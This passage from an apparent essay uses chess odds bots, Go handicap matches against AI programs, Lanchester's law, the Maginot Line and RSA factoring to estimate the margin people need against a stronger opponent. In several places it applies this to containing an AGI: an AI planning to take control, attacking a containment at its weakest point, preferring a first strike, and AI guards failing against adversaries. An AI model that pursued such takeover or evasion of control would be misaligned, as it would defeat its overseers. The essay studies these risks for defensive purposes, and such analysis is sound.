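With the ordinary search, the engine won fewer games when it examined 20,000 positions than when it examined 800. Searching more positions made it play more like the strongest engines in normal chess, which are worse at odds chess. Joshi reports that the bots gained about 150 rating points against people online with the new search.

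This kind of play is risky because it relies on an assumption about the opponent's level. Joshi notes that an engine that assumes a weak opponent will consider moves that work against weak players but could be objectively bad. People who play much better than assumed can punish such moves.

But some of what makes the bots good at giving odds would work against any opponent. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argued that this is true of their habit of avoiding exchanges, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He was replying to a forum member who suggested that the habit probably wouldn't work so well against other engines. Avoiding exchanges also stops people from using the plan that worked so well for titotal. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler thinks that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves,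 and that the side giving odds must often accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns.

### Queen odds against the new bots

Kaufman runs the bots and tunes their settings. In April 2025, he estimated the FIDE rating a player would need to break even with the queen-odds bot at each of several time limits.

| Time for each player | Break-even FIDE rating |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 2850 |
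| 1 minute, plus 1 second per move | about 2550 |
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | about 2350 |
| 10 minutes | about 2200 |
| 10 minutes, plus 5 seconds per move | about 2150 |

The blitz figure of 2350 isn't directly comparable with titotal's result, since titotal may have played without a time limit. The closest comparison is Kaufman's figure for the slowest time limit, although he had less data for it. That break-even rating is about 2150, compared with the roughly 720 implied by titotal's score against Stockfish. Someone who used titotal's games to estimate the rating a human needs to safely accept queen odds from a superhuman engine could have set it about 1,400 points too low, and so judged players to be safe who were not.

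The bots have continued to improve. In December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a player would need to be close to International Master level, a rating of about 2400, to break even in blitz against a bot that starts without its queen. Kaufman reported that a new network released that month was about 50 rating points stronger in tests against other bots.

titotal's main point still stands, since a large enough advantage does beat superior skill if the player has time to use it. Kaufman, who was 78 by then, generally lost to the queen-odds bot in blitz but generally won in slower games. The bots' training changed who could win with an extra queen, and how long they needed to think.

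### Matches against masters and grandmasters

In 2024 the specially trained Leela network gave knight odds to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, as Marcogio9 reported. The best earlier result at those odds and that time limit was by Komodo Dragon, another strong engine, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. The engines' score rose from one third to five sixths, a difference of about 400 rating points, though some of this may reflect the different opponents.

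In May 2025, Kaufman wrote in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that he thought rook odds would be appropriate for Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, in games of three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura had just lost 14 to 2 at knight odds. He lost again at rook odds, 9.5 to 4.5, despite having the white pieces in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose the match, especially by that much. However, Nakamura drew a match of one-minute games against the queen-odds bot.

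Nakamura's defeat was typical. From February 2025 onwards, the rook-odds bot won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, according to Leela Chess Zero. The grandmasters scored about 25% with an extra rook. In 2019, Kaufman had told the forum that even a player just below master strength could beat a top engine at these odds in slow blitz. That may have been true of engines at the time, but it did not predict how well an engine could play after training for rook odds.

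A match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave people far more time, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The bots played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, sometimes a dozen games at once. The organisers offered money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. The engine won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which the formula converts to a performance rating of 2321.

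With only 31 games, the true figure could easily be 100 points higher or lower. The players were also very young, so many were probably better than their ratings, in which case 2321 is too low. In the 17 games against players with master titles, the bot performed at 2417. After the event, Kaufman estimated that a fair match at this time limit would need a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

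The Jerusalem games, in which the players started with an extra rook, also suggest how the engine overcomes a handicap. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Most of the engine's wins came from deep complications that a master can usually work out with enough time, and few came from obvious blunders. The engine gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious error by the player made the game close, and then it usually won through the player's further small errors.

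In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the bot over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against several International Masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed players an extra second per move. In more than 400 games at that speed, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, outscored the bot, by 20 to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32.

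The bot in that challenge used a network trained for rook odds, so an engine may be able to do better. Kaufman's next challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, was at odds of two knights, for which the bot has a dedicated network. He expected only a player of about Xiong's class to win, although one International Master had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games with the extra second per move.

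### How much thinking time changes the result

Extra time helps the player who receives odds more than the engine that gives them, because a player with an extra rook mostly needs to avoid mistakes. The Lc0 project reported in early 2024 that the first knight-odds bot performed at about 2630 FIDE in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In games of one minute plus one second per move, it won 178, drew 2 and lost none.

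After Jerusalem, Kaufman compared the rook-odds bot's performance rating of 2321 there with its 2909 against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, a difference of about 600 points. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at classical speed than in blitz, so he concluded that thinking time matters even more in odds games. But some of the 600 points may have nothing to do with time, because the two groups of opponents differed in strength by more than 500 points and the bot tends to perform better against stronger players.

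The chess programmer Christopher Whittington doubts that fast games prove anything. In the exchange *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington and Kaufman, 2026), he argued that stupid errors are far too easy to make at such speeds and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. But he doubted that a strong grandmaster in blitz plays very differently from an ordinary 2200-rated player with half an hour, and pointed out that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes. Cheating would also be harder to detect in long games.

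The blitz results may be more relevant to containing an AI, because a much faster opponent would leave people little time for each decision. If people could slow the contest down, for instance by making every important action wait for their approval, they would gain some of the advantage that the Jerusalem players had.

### What a piece is worth, and to whom

In the 2019 forum discussion, Kaufman proposed a rule for how the value of a handicap changes with playing strength. If the average rating of the two players is 2000, a knight is worth about 500 rating points and a rook about 700. For any other average rating A, the rule multiplies these values by (A/2000)². At an average of 3000, the multiplier is 2.25, so a knight is worth about 1,125 points.

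Improving the weaker player therefore both narrows the rating gap and makes the handicap more valuable. Suppose a player rated 2400 gives a knight to one rated 1800. Under the rule, the knight is worth 551 points at their average rating of 2100, which leaves the weaker player 49 points short of closing the 600-point gap. If the weaker player improves to 2000, the gap falls to 400 and the knight's value rises to 605, putting that player 205 points ahead, so a 200-point improvement shifts the balance by 254 points. If something similar holds outside chess, money spent on making defenders more competent would also increase the value of the resources they already have.

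titotal's games don't fit the rule. With an average rating of about 2325, the rule makes a rook worth around 950 points, so titotal should have scored about one point in 5,700 games. titotal actually scored one and a half in about 50. Kaufman based the rule on games between much more evenly matched players, and it may not extend to a gap of 2,449 points. But the direction of the error is also what one would expect if Stockfish was wasting much of its skill.

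The trained bots lose much less strength than Stockfish with each additional piece they give up. Lc0 estimated at the end of 2024 that each point of material changes the bot's performance by roughly 70 rating points, with the queen at 9 points and a rook at 4.6. Giving up a queen instead of a rook should therefore lower the bot's performance by about 300 rating points. Titotal's scores above suggest that the same change lowered Stockfish's performance by more than 1,000. Small samples and the large rating gap make that figure unreliable, but it is more than three times the estimate for the bot.

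The order of the handicaps is less obvious than beginners' piece values suggest. Kaufman now thinks that the usual values apply to the endgame. In the starting position, according to Leela Chess Zero, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8, with the pawn in front of the king's bishop counting as 1. An extra rook is therefore only slightly better than an extra knight at the start, which may be why Nakamura gained less from the larger handicap than he expected.

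### What people learned by losing

The bots' opponents also improved. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and said his earlier practice in one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had been quite helpful. The bots had played more than a million games in total by December 2025, so anyone could learn how they play by playing them repeatedly, even if they lost. In a critical try, people would have only the equivalent of Xiong's first day, because they could not lose and try again.

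The engine had even more practice than the people did. Its developers could generate hundreds of thousands of games against imitation humans and keep the networks that won most often. An AI planning to take control would have no record of earlier takeovers to learn from. However, a reader of titotal's essay pointed out that an AI may have taken in nearly all the world's recorded information, including a great deal about the mistakes people make. Nobody knows how well that would substitute for practice games.

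People can use opponent-specific play too. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, found that he could block the position with pawns and then move his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew 5 of 14 blitz games against the rook-odds bot this way or by similar means, and lost the other 9. In the thread where Brunetti and Kaufman argued, Restrepo also reported drawing nine of ten games against the queen-for-knight bot and losing one. That was in late 2024, before the search improved, but it is still remarkable compared with the results of the masters who later tried to win the prize.

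Restrepo had an easier goal than the players competing for Kaufman's prize, who needed more wins than losses. People containing an AI would also have an easier goal if they only wanted to remain in control, because they could accept a draw. Draws are relatively easy to get against the bots, which play as if the opponent were strong enough to break even at the given odds and so usually accept a draw by repetition when they are far behind. A handicap measured in these games therefore depends on the engine's goal as well as its skill. An AI that counted a stalemate as a loss would keep taking risks to avoid one.

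## Go handicaps and the forecasts experts made in advance

Long before any program could beat a professional, Go players were asking how large a handicap they would need against a perfect player, whom they called the God of Go. Some of the strongest players of the twentieth century gave a specific number. Programs are now far stronger than people, so we can compare an expert forecast with later games. The forecasters couldn't play such an opponent and adjust their estimates after losing, so they were in roughly the same position as people who must choose a handicap against an AGI in advance.

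### What a handicap stone is worth

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so White normally receives 6.5 or 7.5 points, called komi, in compensation. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places between two and nine stones on the board before White's first move. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a chapter on a site that teaches Go, explains that White also gives up the komi, except for half a point to prevent a tie. Traditionally, each stone makes up for a difference of one rank between the players. As with chess pieces, a stone is worth more to a stronger player.

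A two-stone handicap is worth about 18 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts Black's starting lead at around 17 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from Hong Kong, gives 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. Such estimates come from Go programs and assume both sides play about as well as the program from then on, so a much weaker player with the same lead has a much smaller chance of winning.

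Because Go is scored in points, the handicap question has a more exact form than it does in chess. Let H be the lead that the handicap gives Black, L the total number of points that Black's mistakes cost during the game, and M the total that White's mistakes cost. Black's winning margin is then

$$\text{margin} = H - L + M$$

A perfect White makes no mistakes, so M is 0 and Black wins whenever L is smaller than H. The number of stones a player needs against the God of Go therefore depends only on how many points that player loses through mistakes in a typical game. With two stones, Black can lose about 18 points and still win. In a 240-move game, that is an average of 0.15 points for each of Black's 120 moves.

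### What the professionals guessed

Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, thought a two-stone handicap would be enough for an even match against the God of Go, according to Go Magic. Lee Sedol, who dominated Go for about a decade before 2016, gave the same answer, and most professionals seem to have agreed.

A more detailed version appears in *Code Name* (2026), a discussion on the forum Life In 19x19. One member, quoting from memory, said Go Seigen had called the result uncertain with two stones, was quite sure he would win with three, and could bet his life on four. Another remembered only that some professionals claimed they would always beat God with three stones, or perhaps four. The wording and attribution are therefore doubtful, but the versions are compatible, and they put the break-even handicap for a top player at about two stones.

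The remark about betting one's life is the closest to the problem of a critical try. Whoever made it wanted twice the break-even handicap before accepting a game with their life at stake.

Shin Jinseo of South Korea, now the world's top-ranked player, was reported in 2019 as claiming that top professionals would never need four stones against an AI. Sorin (2019), in *3 stones handicap against AI*, asked other forum members whether this was right. One answered that it could be true however much the programs improved. If the best humans are three stones weaker than perfect play, even a perfect program could not expect to win after giving them four.

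Another member noticed a gap in that argument. A program trained to provoke typical human mistakes might be able to give more stones than a perfect player could. This member guessed that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". In the formula above, the Devil plays slightly bad moves, which raise M, because they raise L even more. The same kind of opponent-specific play made Leela much better than Stockfish at giving odds in chess. Someone else doubted that trickery could be worth two stones against professionals.

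### Forecasts that failed

The same community was much worse at predicting when strong programs would arrive. Fortune (2016) reported that experts had expected programs to need at least another decade to beat a professional, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. A member of the 2019 forum discussion had bet a friend that no computer would beat a top professional within five years, and lost.

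Professionals also misjudged AlphaGo after they had seen it play. Based on its games against Fan, they estimated that it would need at least two handicap stones against Lee, as Go Magic recounts. Lee thought he might lose one of the five games at most, but he lost four.

So professionals had a reasonable idea of how far they were from perfect play, but were wrong by more than two stones about a particular program. Part of the reason may be that the program's strength was changing so quickly. In 1998, people could beat Go programs that started with 25 to 30 extra stones. In 2008, a program called MoGo beat a professional after starting with nine extra stones. By January 2018, a program was giving professionals two stones and usually winning. The handicap had shifted by at least eleven stones in about ten years, so anyone still relying on the 2008 result would have been wrong about which side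 needed the extra stones.

### Fine Art against professionals

In January 2018, Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, played professionals after giving them a two-stone handicap. After an upgrade on 10 January, it won 30 of 34 of these games, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. On 17 January it gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and beat him in only 77 moves. Ke admitted that Fine Art was as strong as he was even when it gave him two stones.

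The professionals scored 4 out of 34, or 12%, which by the Elo formula put them about 350 rating points short of an even score. This suggests that two stones were too few for most professionals, and Fine Art was presumably still short of perfect. The result doesn't refute the old guess, though, because Go Seigen and Lee were talking about players of their own class, and Ke's remark matches their guess almost exactly.

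### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The best-known test came in July 2026, when Shin played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. According to 인사이트's *2점 깔고 도전합니다"... 신진서 9단이 '3억+제네시스' 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (2026), a Korean news report from before the match, Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought that he could not win an even game, that three stones would favour him, and that two were worth trying.

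Many others in the Go world were less hopeful and thought that even one win would be a meaningful achievement, according to *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* (김, 2026, ZDNet Korea). Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

Shin also had much more time. He had five hours for each game and then a 30-second allowance, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which is modest hardware for 2026. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the stones and the extra time together were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. The match therefore didn't measure what two stones are worth by themselves.

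The last column of the table gives KataGo's net gain during each game (L − M in the formula), assuming Shin started 18 points ahead.

| Date | Moves | Result | KataGo's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | more than 18 points |
| 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 | 13.5 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 6.5 points |

In the first game, Shin launched an early counterattack, KataGo answered it severely, and he eventually resigned (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes Shin explaining that he had simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting and easy losses. In 2022, Shin's moves matched KataGo's 37.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the average professional. But the moves that suit KataGo often lead to complicated fights, in which a person is likely to make serious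 mistakes.

Shin changed his approach for the second game. He opened with the "flying knife", a long, standard sequence of moves that fills much of one corner. This left KataGo less of the board in which to catch up and Shin fewer difficult decisions to make. In the middle of the game he came under so much pressure that he thought he was losing, but he recovered and won. In the third game he avoided complicated fights almost entirely and built up territory at the top and in the centre. He said afterwards that it had not been easy to put aside his usual style and play defensively.

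羊城晚报 describes another reason to avoid fights. When an AI attacks, or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, its opponent assumes that the AI has already worked out the consequences. A professional might challenge such a move from a person, but even a good player tends to back away when a program plays it, so believing that the opponent is stronger becomes a disadvantage in itself.

Shin observed that KataGo doesn't gamble when it is behind, which made his defensive plan easier to carry out. He considered its perfectionism a weakness. Stockfish has a similar problem at chess odds. Live in the Future points out that more training for handicap games might widen the gap again. Two stones might then be too few for Shin, even with five hours to think.

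The same article takes the fall from more than 18 points to 6.5 as a sign that the gap between Shin and KataGo depends on style. That is plausible, given what Shin said about the games, but three results are too few to establish it. A player who is safely ahead often gives up a few points to avoid risk, so the final margin is also a poor measure of how well either side played.

Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's chances precisely. His two wins are compatible with a true winning probability of anything from about 9% to 99%. But they suggest that Shin, with his time advantage, had a better chance than the professionals who faced Fine Art, since someone with a 12% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 4% of the time.

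Shin lost the first game, which matters more for a critical try. The handicap was the same in all three games, and he had studied with KataGo for years, but he needed a defeat to learn how to use his lead. If the match had been a single game, people would have concluded that two stones were not enough.

### Finding a handicap by moving it up and down

Go players normally find the right handicap by adding a stone after the weaker player loses and removing one after they win. An event in Seoul on 14 April 2026 applied this method to an AI called GreenSpot. Startuprecipe's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), which reproduces the organisers' announcement, gives the rules. Seven professionals, ranked roughly between 313th and 446th in the world, would play one game each. They would have five minutes, then three 30-second overtime periods, and GreenSpot would run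 on a single graphics card. The bonus for winning doubled with each stone removed from the handicap, from one million won at six stones to 64 million in an even game, which gave the players good reason to try hard at any handicap.

A participant in the forum discussion *Code Name* looked up the results on the game server. The professionals won both games at six stones, one of three at five stones, and the only game at four stones. They lost the only game at three stones. Only one order of play fits both these totals and the rule for changing the handicap.

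| Game | Stones | Professional's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | lost |
| 2 | 6 | won |
| 3 | 5 | lost |
| 4 | 6 | won |
| 5 | 5 | won |
| 6 | 4 | won |
| 7 | 3 | lost on time |

The method works because it pushes the handicap towards the break-even point from either side. If p(h) is the weaker player's chance of winning with h stones, the handicap rises by one with probability 1 − p(h) and falls by one with probability p(h). Its expected change after a game is

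$$(1 - p(h)) - p(h) = 1 - 2p(h)$$

The expected change in the handicap is positive when the weaker player wins less than half the time, negative when they win more than half, and zero at the break-even handicap. After many games, the handicap fluctuates around that point. The average over these seven games was just under five stones, but seven games are too few for a precise estimate, and the loss at three stones came from running out of time.

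Five stones is far more than the two that Go Seigen and Lee thought they would need. But those two were among the best players of their eras and were presumably imagining serious games, whereas the professionals in Seoul were well below the top and had to play quickly. GreenSpot, a test version of the BlueSpot AI planned for a later main event, may also be closer to the Devil than to God. The organisers argued that the best move against another AI is not necessarily the best move against a person, and a forum member wondered whether they had trained GreenSpot to complicate the position and provoke mistakes.

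The up-and-down method requires the weaker player to lose sometimes. In Seoul, the professionals lost three of seven games, including the first. If that loss had prevented any further games, the organisers would have learned only that five stones are sometimes too few.

Even if the professionals had started with a very large handicap, finding the break-even point would have meant reducing it until they started to lose. If they had won with nine stones, then eight, then seven, they would know that each handicap had been enough once, but not how close they were to the break-even point.

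### A weakness that professional games did not reveal

Programs that beat nearly every professional can still lose to very poor players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) notes that these adversaries won over 99% of their games when KataGo played without search, relying on its neural network's immediate judgement instead of looking ahead. They still won more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

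They won by leading KataGo into positions that it badly misjudged, mostly ones in which a group of stones forms a ring. They were weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat them easily. People could also learn the method and use it without a computer's help. In the formula, KataGo's M is small in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows how to create these positions can make it enormous.

The Elo scale can't represent such results. By its formula, a player who scores 97% is about 600 points stronger than its opponent, so the adversaries should have been far stronger than KataGo, which is itself far stronger than any amateur. Yet amateurs beat the adversaries. A single rating for each player predicts results only when a player's strength doesn't depend much on the opponent.

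In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues then tried three ways to repair KataGo's weakness: training on examples made by hand, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

A superintelligence might also have a weakness that people could use, but they would have to know it before a critical try. The adversaries found KataGo's weakness by playing it over and over while it stayed the same, and losing did them no harm. The result also counts against relying on AIs to guard other AIs, because a guard could do extremely well in every ordinary test and still fail against an opponent that had found its weakness.

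### Why the old guesses came close

Two stones was a good guess for the very best players. Ke thought two stones made him Fine Art's equal, and Shin won two games out of three with two stones and a great deal of extra time. But no one has tested the guess against a perfect player, and it could still prove too low against a better program or with more computing time.

Human players had also changed since Go Seigen's time. Shin credits KataGo, the AI he played against, with a large part of his rise to the top. Players who had never studied with such programs might well have needed more stones. One reason is that past professionals shared assumptions about which moves were good. A participant in the 2019 discussion observed that when a professional made a mistake, the opponent, who saw the position the same way, often made a compensating mistake at once. Neither player would have counted such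 mistakes when estimating how far they were from perfect play.

Go's fixed rules helped the forecasters, because a player can lose an 18-point lead only by making mistakes on the board. But an AGI would not have to keep to the kind of contest people had prepared for.

Go players also had centuries of experience with handicaps. A professional had taken stones from teachers and given them to pupils, and knew from many games how much difference each stone made. The forecast about the God of Go extended this scale, which players already used constantly, by a few stones. People have no such scale for estimating their advantages over an AGI.

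The most important difference may be that there is a limit to how well anyone can play Go. Even if professionals had no idea how a perfect player would think, they could lose only so many points through their own mistakes, and a stronger AI could increase that number only by provoking more mistakes. Lee completely misjudged AlphaGo but did not have to change his estimate for the God of Go. Some real-world tasks probably have a similar limit, but nobody has shown that the best humans are close to it in persuasion, engineering or strategy.

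## War, codes and other contests outside board games

Generals and code designers also have to judge in advance how large an advantage is enough, but without the fixed rules that helped Go players. An army can arrive by an unguarded road, and a codebreaker can invent a method nobody had thought of when the code came into use. Both professions have still produced formulas for the advantage they need, and some of their forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened.

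### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia independently worked out how numbers trade against quality in battle. Suppose Red has A soldiers, each of whom puts α enemies out of action per hour, and Blue has B soldiers, each of whom puts β out of action. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

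$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes the right-hand sides equal, so αA² and βB² fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. The side with the larger quantity at the start still has soldiers when the other has none. The two sides are evenly matched when

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^2$$

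If Blue fights a war with 100 soldiers against 300, each must be nine times as effective as an enemy soldier for Blue to break even despite this handicap. The threefold difference in numbers is squared because a larger army shoots more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

The exponent depends on how people fight. It is 1 when each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time, as with spears. Some modellers of modern war use 1.5 as a compromise. The table gives the quality advantage the smaller side needs.

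| Outnumbered by | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

The first row corresponds to the 30% lead in material that titotal had with an extra queen. titotal thought that people would need far more than a 30% lead in numbers against an AGI, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. The table supports this, because 30% more soldiers make up for less than a twofold difference in quality.

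A good commander can also reduce how much more effective the smaller force's soldiers need to be. If Blue's 100 soldiers can fight the 300 in three groups of 100, one after another, each group uses up α × 100² of Blue's β × 100². Blue then breaks even with soldiers three times as effective, instead of nine. The law also assumes that losses build up gradually, so it doesn't apply if one side destroys much of the other in a first strike. An AI that had a choice would presumably prefer that kind of attack.

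### How force ratios did in real battles

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz studied past battles and concluded that, in the Europe of his day, even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy with twice as many men. Like Kaufman's estimates for chess, this conclusion rests on many contests between roughly similar opponents, so it would be risky to apply it to an opponent of a different kind.

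Soldiers have a better-known rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. Under the square law, this implies that a good position makes each defender nine times as effective. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the rule in the late 1980s to argue that NATO could stop a Soviet attack in Europe. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution replied that it had no sound basis in the historical data, since attackers had often won with less. Mearsheimer answered that the rule covered forces of similar quality at the point of attack, not whole wars. This restriction makes the rule more plausible but much less useful, because someone who doesn't know the relative quality of the two sides can't apply it.

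Robert Helmbold, who analysed battles for the US Army, found that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won. A measure of the defender's advantage worked much better, but Helmbold calculated it from the strength of both armies before and after the battle. Like an Elo rating, it depends on results, so nobody can calculate it before the first fight.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle reached a similar conclusion about whole wars in *Military Power* (2004). The usual measures of national strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars hardly better than a coin toss. Biddle thought that how armies used their forces mattered more, especially whether they took cover, dispersed, kept reserves and combined different weapons well. Troops who do this lose far fewer people to modern weapons than troops who don't.

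The 1991 Gulf War tested several forecasts of American deaths. The United States and its allies had to drive a large, dug-in Iraqi army with recent experience of war out of Kuwait. Epstein forecast roughly 1,000 to 4,000 American deaths. The Center for Defense Information, another Washington research group, expected about 10,000, and Mearsheimer expected fewer than 1,000. Just under 150 Americans died in battle, about 35 of them from friendly fire. Epstein's lowest figure was around seven times the actual number, and the Center's was nearly seventy times.

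Biddle later argued that better technology alone could not explain such a one-sided result. American tank crews could see through smoke and sand with thermal sights, but the Iraqis had also prepared their positions badly and posted too few sentries. In simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their mistakes or the Americans lacked their technical advantages. If Biddle is right, one cannot assign separate values to skill and technology and add them up, as chess players do with a knight and a rook.

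The forecasters' mistake did not hurt the Americans, who had prepared for much worse, but the same mistake was disastrous for Iraq. In July 1990 Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle, and he was relying on an army that proved unable to inflict losses anywhere near that. People who trust their numbers and prepared positions against a more capable AI would be in a similar situation to Iraq's.

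Even a correct forecast of losses would not always identify the winner. In the First Indochina War, the Viet Minh lost roughly three soldiers for each one the French lost, but it was the French who withdrew.

### The Maginot Line

France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 to prevent a sudden German attack from winning a war before the French army could respond. The forts had air conditioning and underground railways to protect their supplies. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* points out that they would easily have held in the First World War, the war from which France had learned what a fort needs.

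The line protected some borders more heavily than others. The Ardennes, a region of forested hills in Belgium and Luxembourg, seemed to need less protection because an army would struggle to cross it. The French command expected a crossing to take at least three days and more probably a week, with French aircraft slowing it further, which would leave time to bring up troops. The margin was the number of days Germany needed to cross minus the number France needed to respond.

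Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its planners had carefully organised the move through the forest, and its fighters kept French aircraft away from the columns. German tanks reached the river Meuse, on the far side of the forest, on the third day. French officers thought the Germans would then have to wait for heavy artillery, as an army would have done in 1918, but the Germans used bombers instead and crossed the next day. The best French and British divisions had meanwhile advanced into Belgium to meet the attack they expected there, and the Germans cut them off by reaching the Channel on 20 May. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

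The lower French figure for the crossing was almost correct. France lost its margin because it planned around the more likely figure and because its estimate of the river crossing came from the last war. Some French officials had also seen and ignored war-game results suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes.

The forts mostly worked, and Germany attacked elsewhere because of them. Germany had first planned its main attack further north, roughly where France expected it, and its generals changed the plan only a few months before the invasion. The French defence therefore suited the plan Germany had for most of the time France could prepare. A margin measured against one plan is a poor guide to how a defence will hold against an opponent who can study it and choose another plan. If an AI can do this, the containment's strength at its weakest point matters much more than its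 average strength.

Yudkowsky uses the case to show that a country gets one try at a serious war. But Germany also had one try, and it won. If the attack had stalled in the forest, with its best tanks in columns on narrow roads, Germany might not have had another chance.

The British army lost the same campaign and left most of its equipment behind at Dunkirk. The defeat that ended a critical try for France left Britain able to rebuild its army and fight on, because the German tanks couldn't cross the Channel. Whether a failure is final therefore depends partly on what stands behind the first line of defence, and people can decide that in advance.

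### How code designers calculate a margin

Code designers can measure their margin more exactly than generals can. If the fastest known attack takes 2^k operations and the richest plausible attacker could carry out 2^c, the margin is k − c bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For example, if the fastest known attack on a code takes 2^128 operations and the attacker can manage 2^80, the margin is 48 bits, so the attacker would need about 280 trillion times more computing power.

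k depends on the best attack people know of, which may not be the best one possible. If someone publishes an attack that takes 2^90 operations, the margin drops from 48 bits to 10, even though the code and everyone's computers haven't changed.

RSA, one of the most widely used codes, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring the product is very hard. In August 1977, RSA's inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published a coded message in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Reading it would require factoring a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. Cook (2025), in *Looking back at Martin Gardner’s RSA article*, sees some tension between that estimate and the offer of a prize.

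The message took 17 years to decode. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the decoded message, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe how they did it and try to work out where Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years came from. Rivest had assumed a machine that performs a billion multiplications per second on numbers of this size, so his estimate implies about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis at the time would have needed at most a tenth of that. Rivest may have miscounted the zeros, in which case the correct figure would be 4 quadrillion years.

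The tenfold error was small compared with the later improvement in factoring methods. By 1994, a newer method would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 with 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or two months on Rivest's imaginary machine. Better mathematics alone had cut the work from the corrected estimate of about 2^107 multiplications to about 2^52, removing some 55 bits of margin.

The quadratic sieve, the method that Atkins and colleagues used, finds factors indirectly, by looking for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, 10² and 3² both leave 9 when divided by 91. The difference between 10 and 3 is 7, which is a factor of 91, and the other factor is 13. For RSA-129, about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines spent almost 220 days collecting over eight million partial results. Another 45 hours of computation combined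 these into suitable pairs of squares. Each pair had an even chance of yielding the factors, and the fourth pair did.

Forecasts were much more accurate for a method that people already understood. Researchers used the time needed for a 116-digit number to predict that the quadratic sieve would need 950 units of computing for a 120-digit one, and it took 825. Extrapolating from there to RSA-129 gave 4,200 units, and the actual figure was between 4,000 and 6,000. So experts could predict how much more computing a known attack would need for a slightly harder problem, but not what attacks people had yet to invent. The team concluded that it was probably better to make no firm prediction about the larger numbers then in common use.

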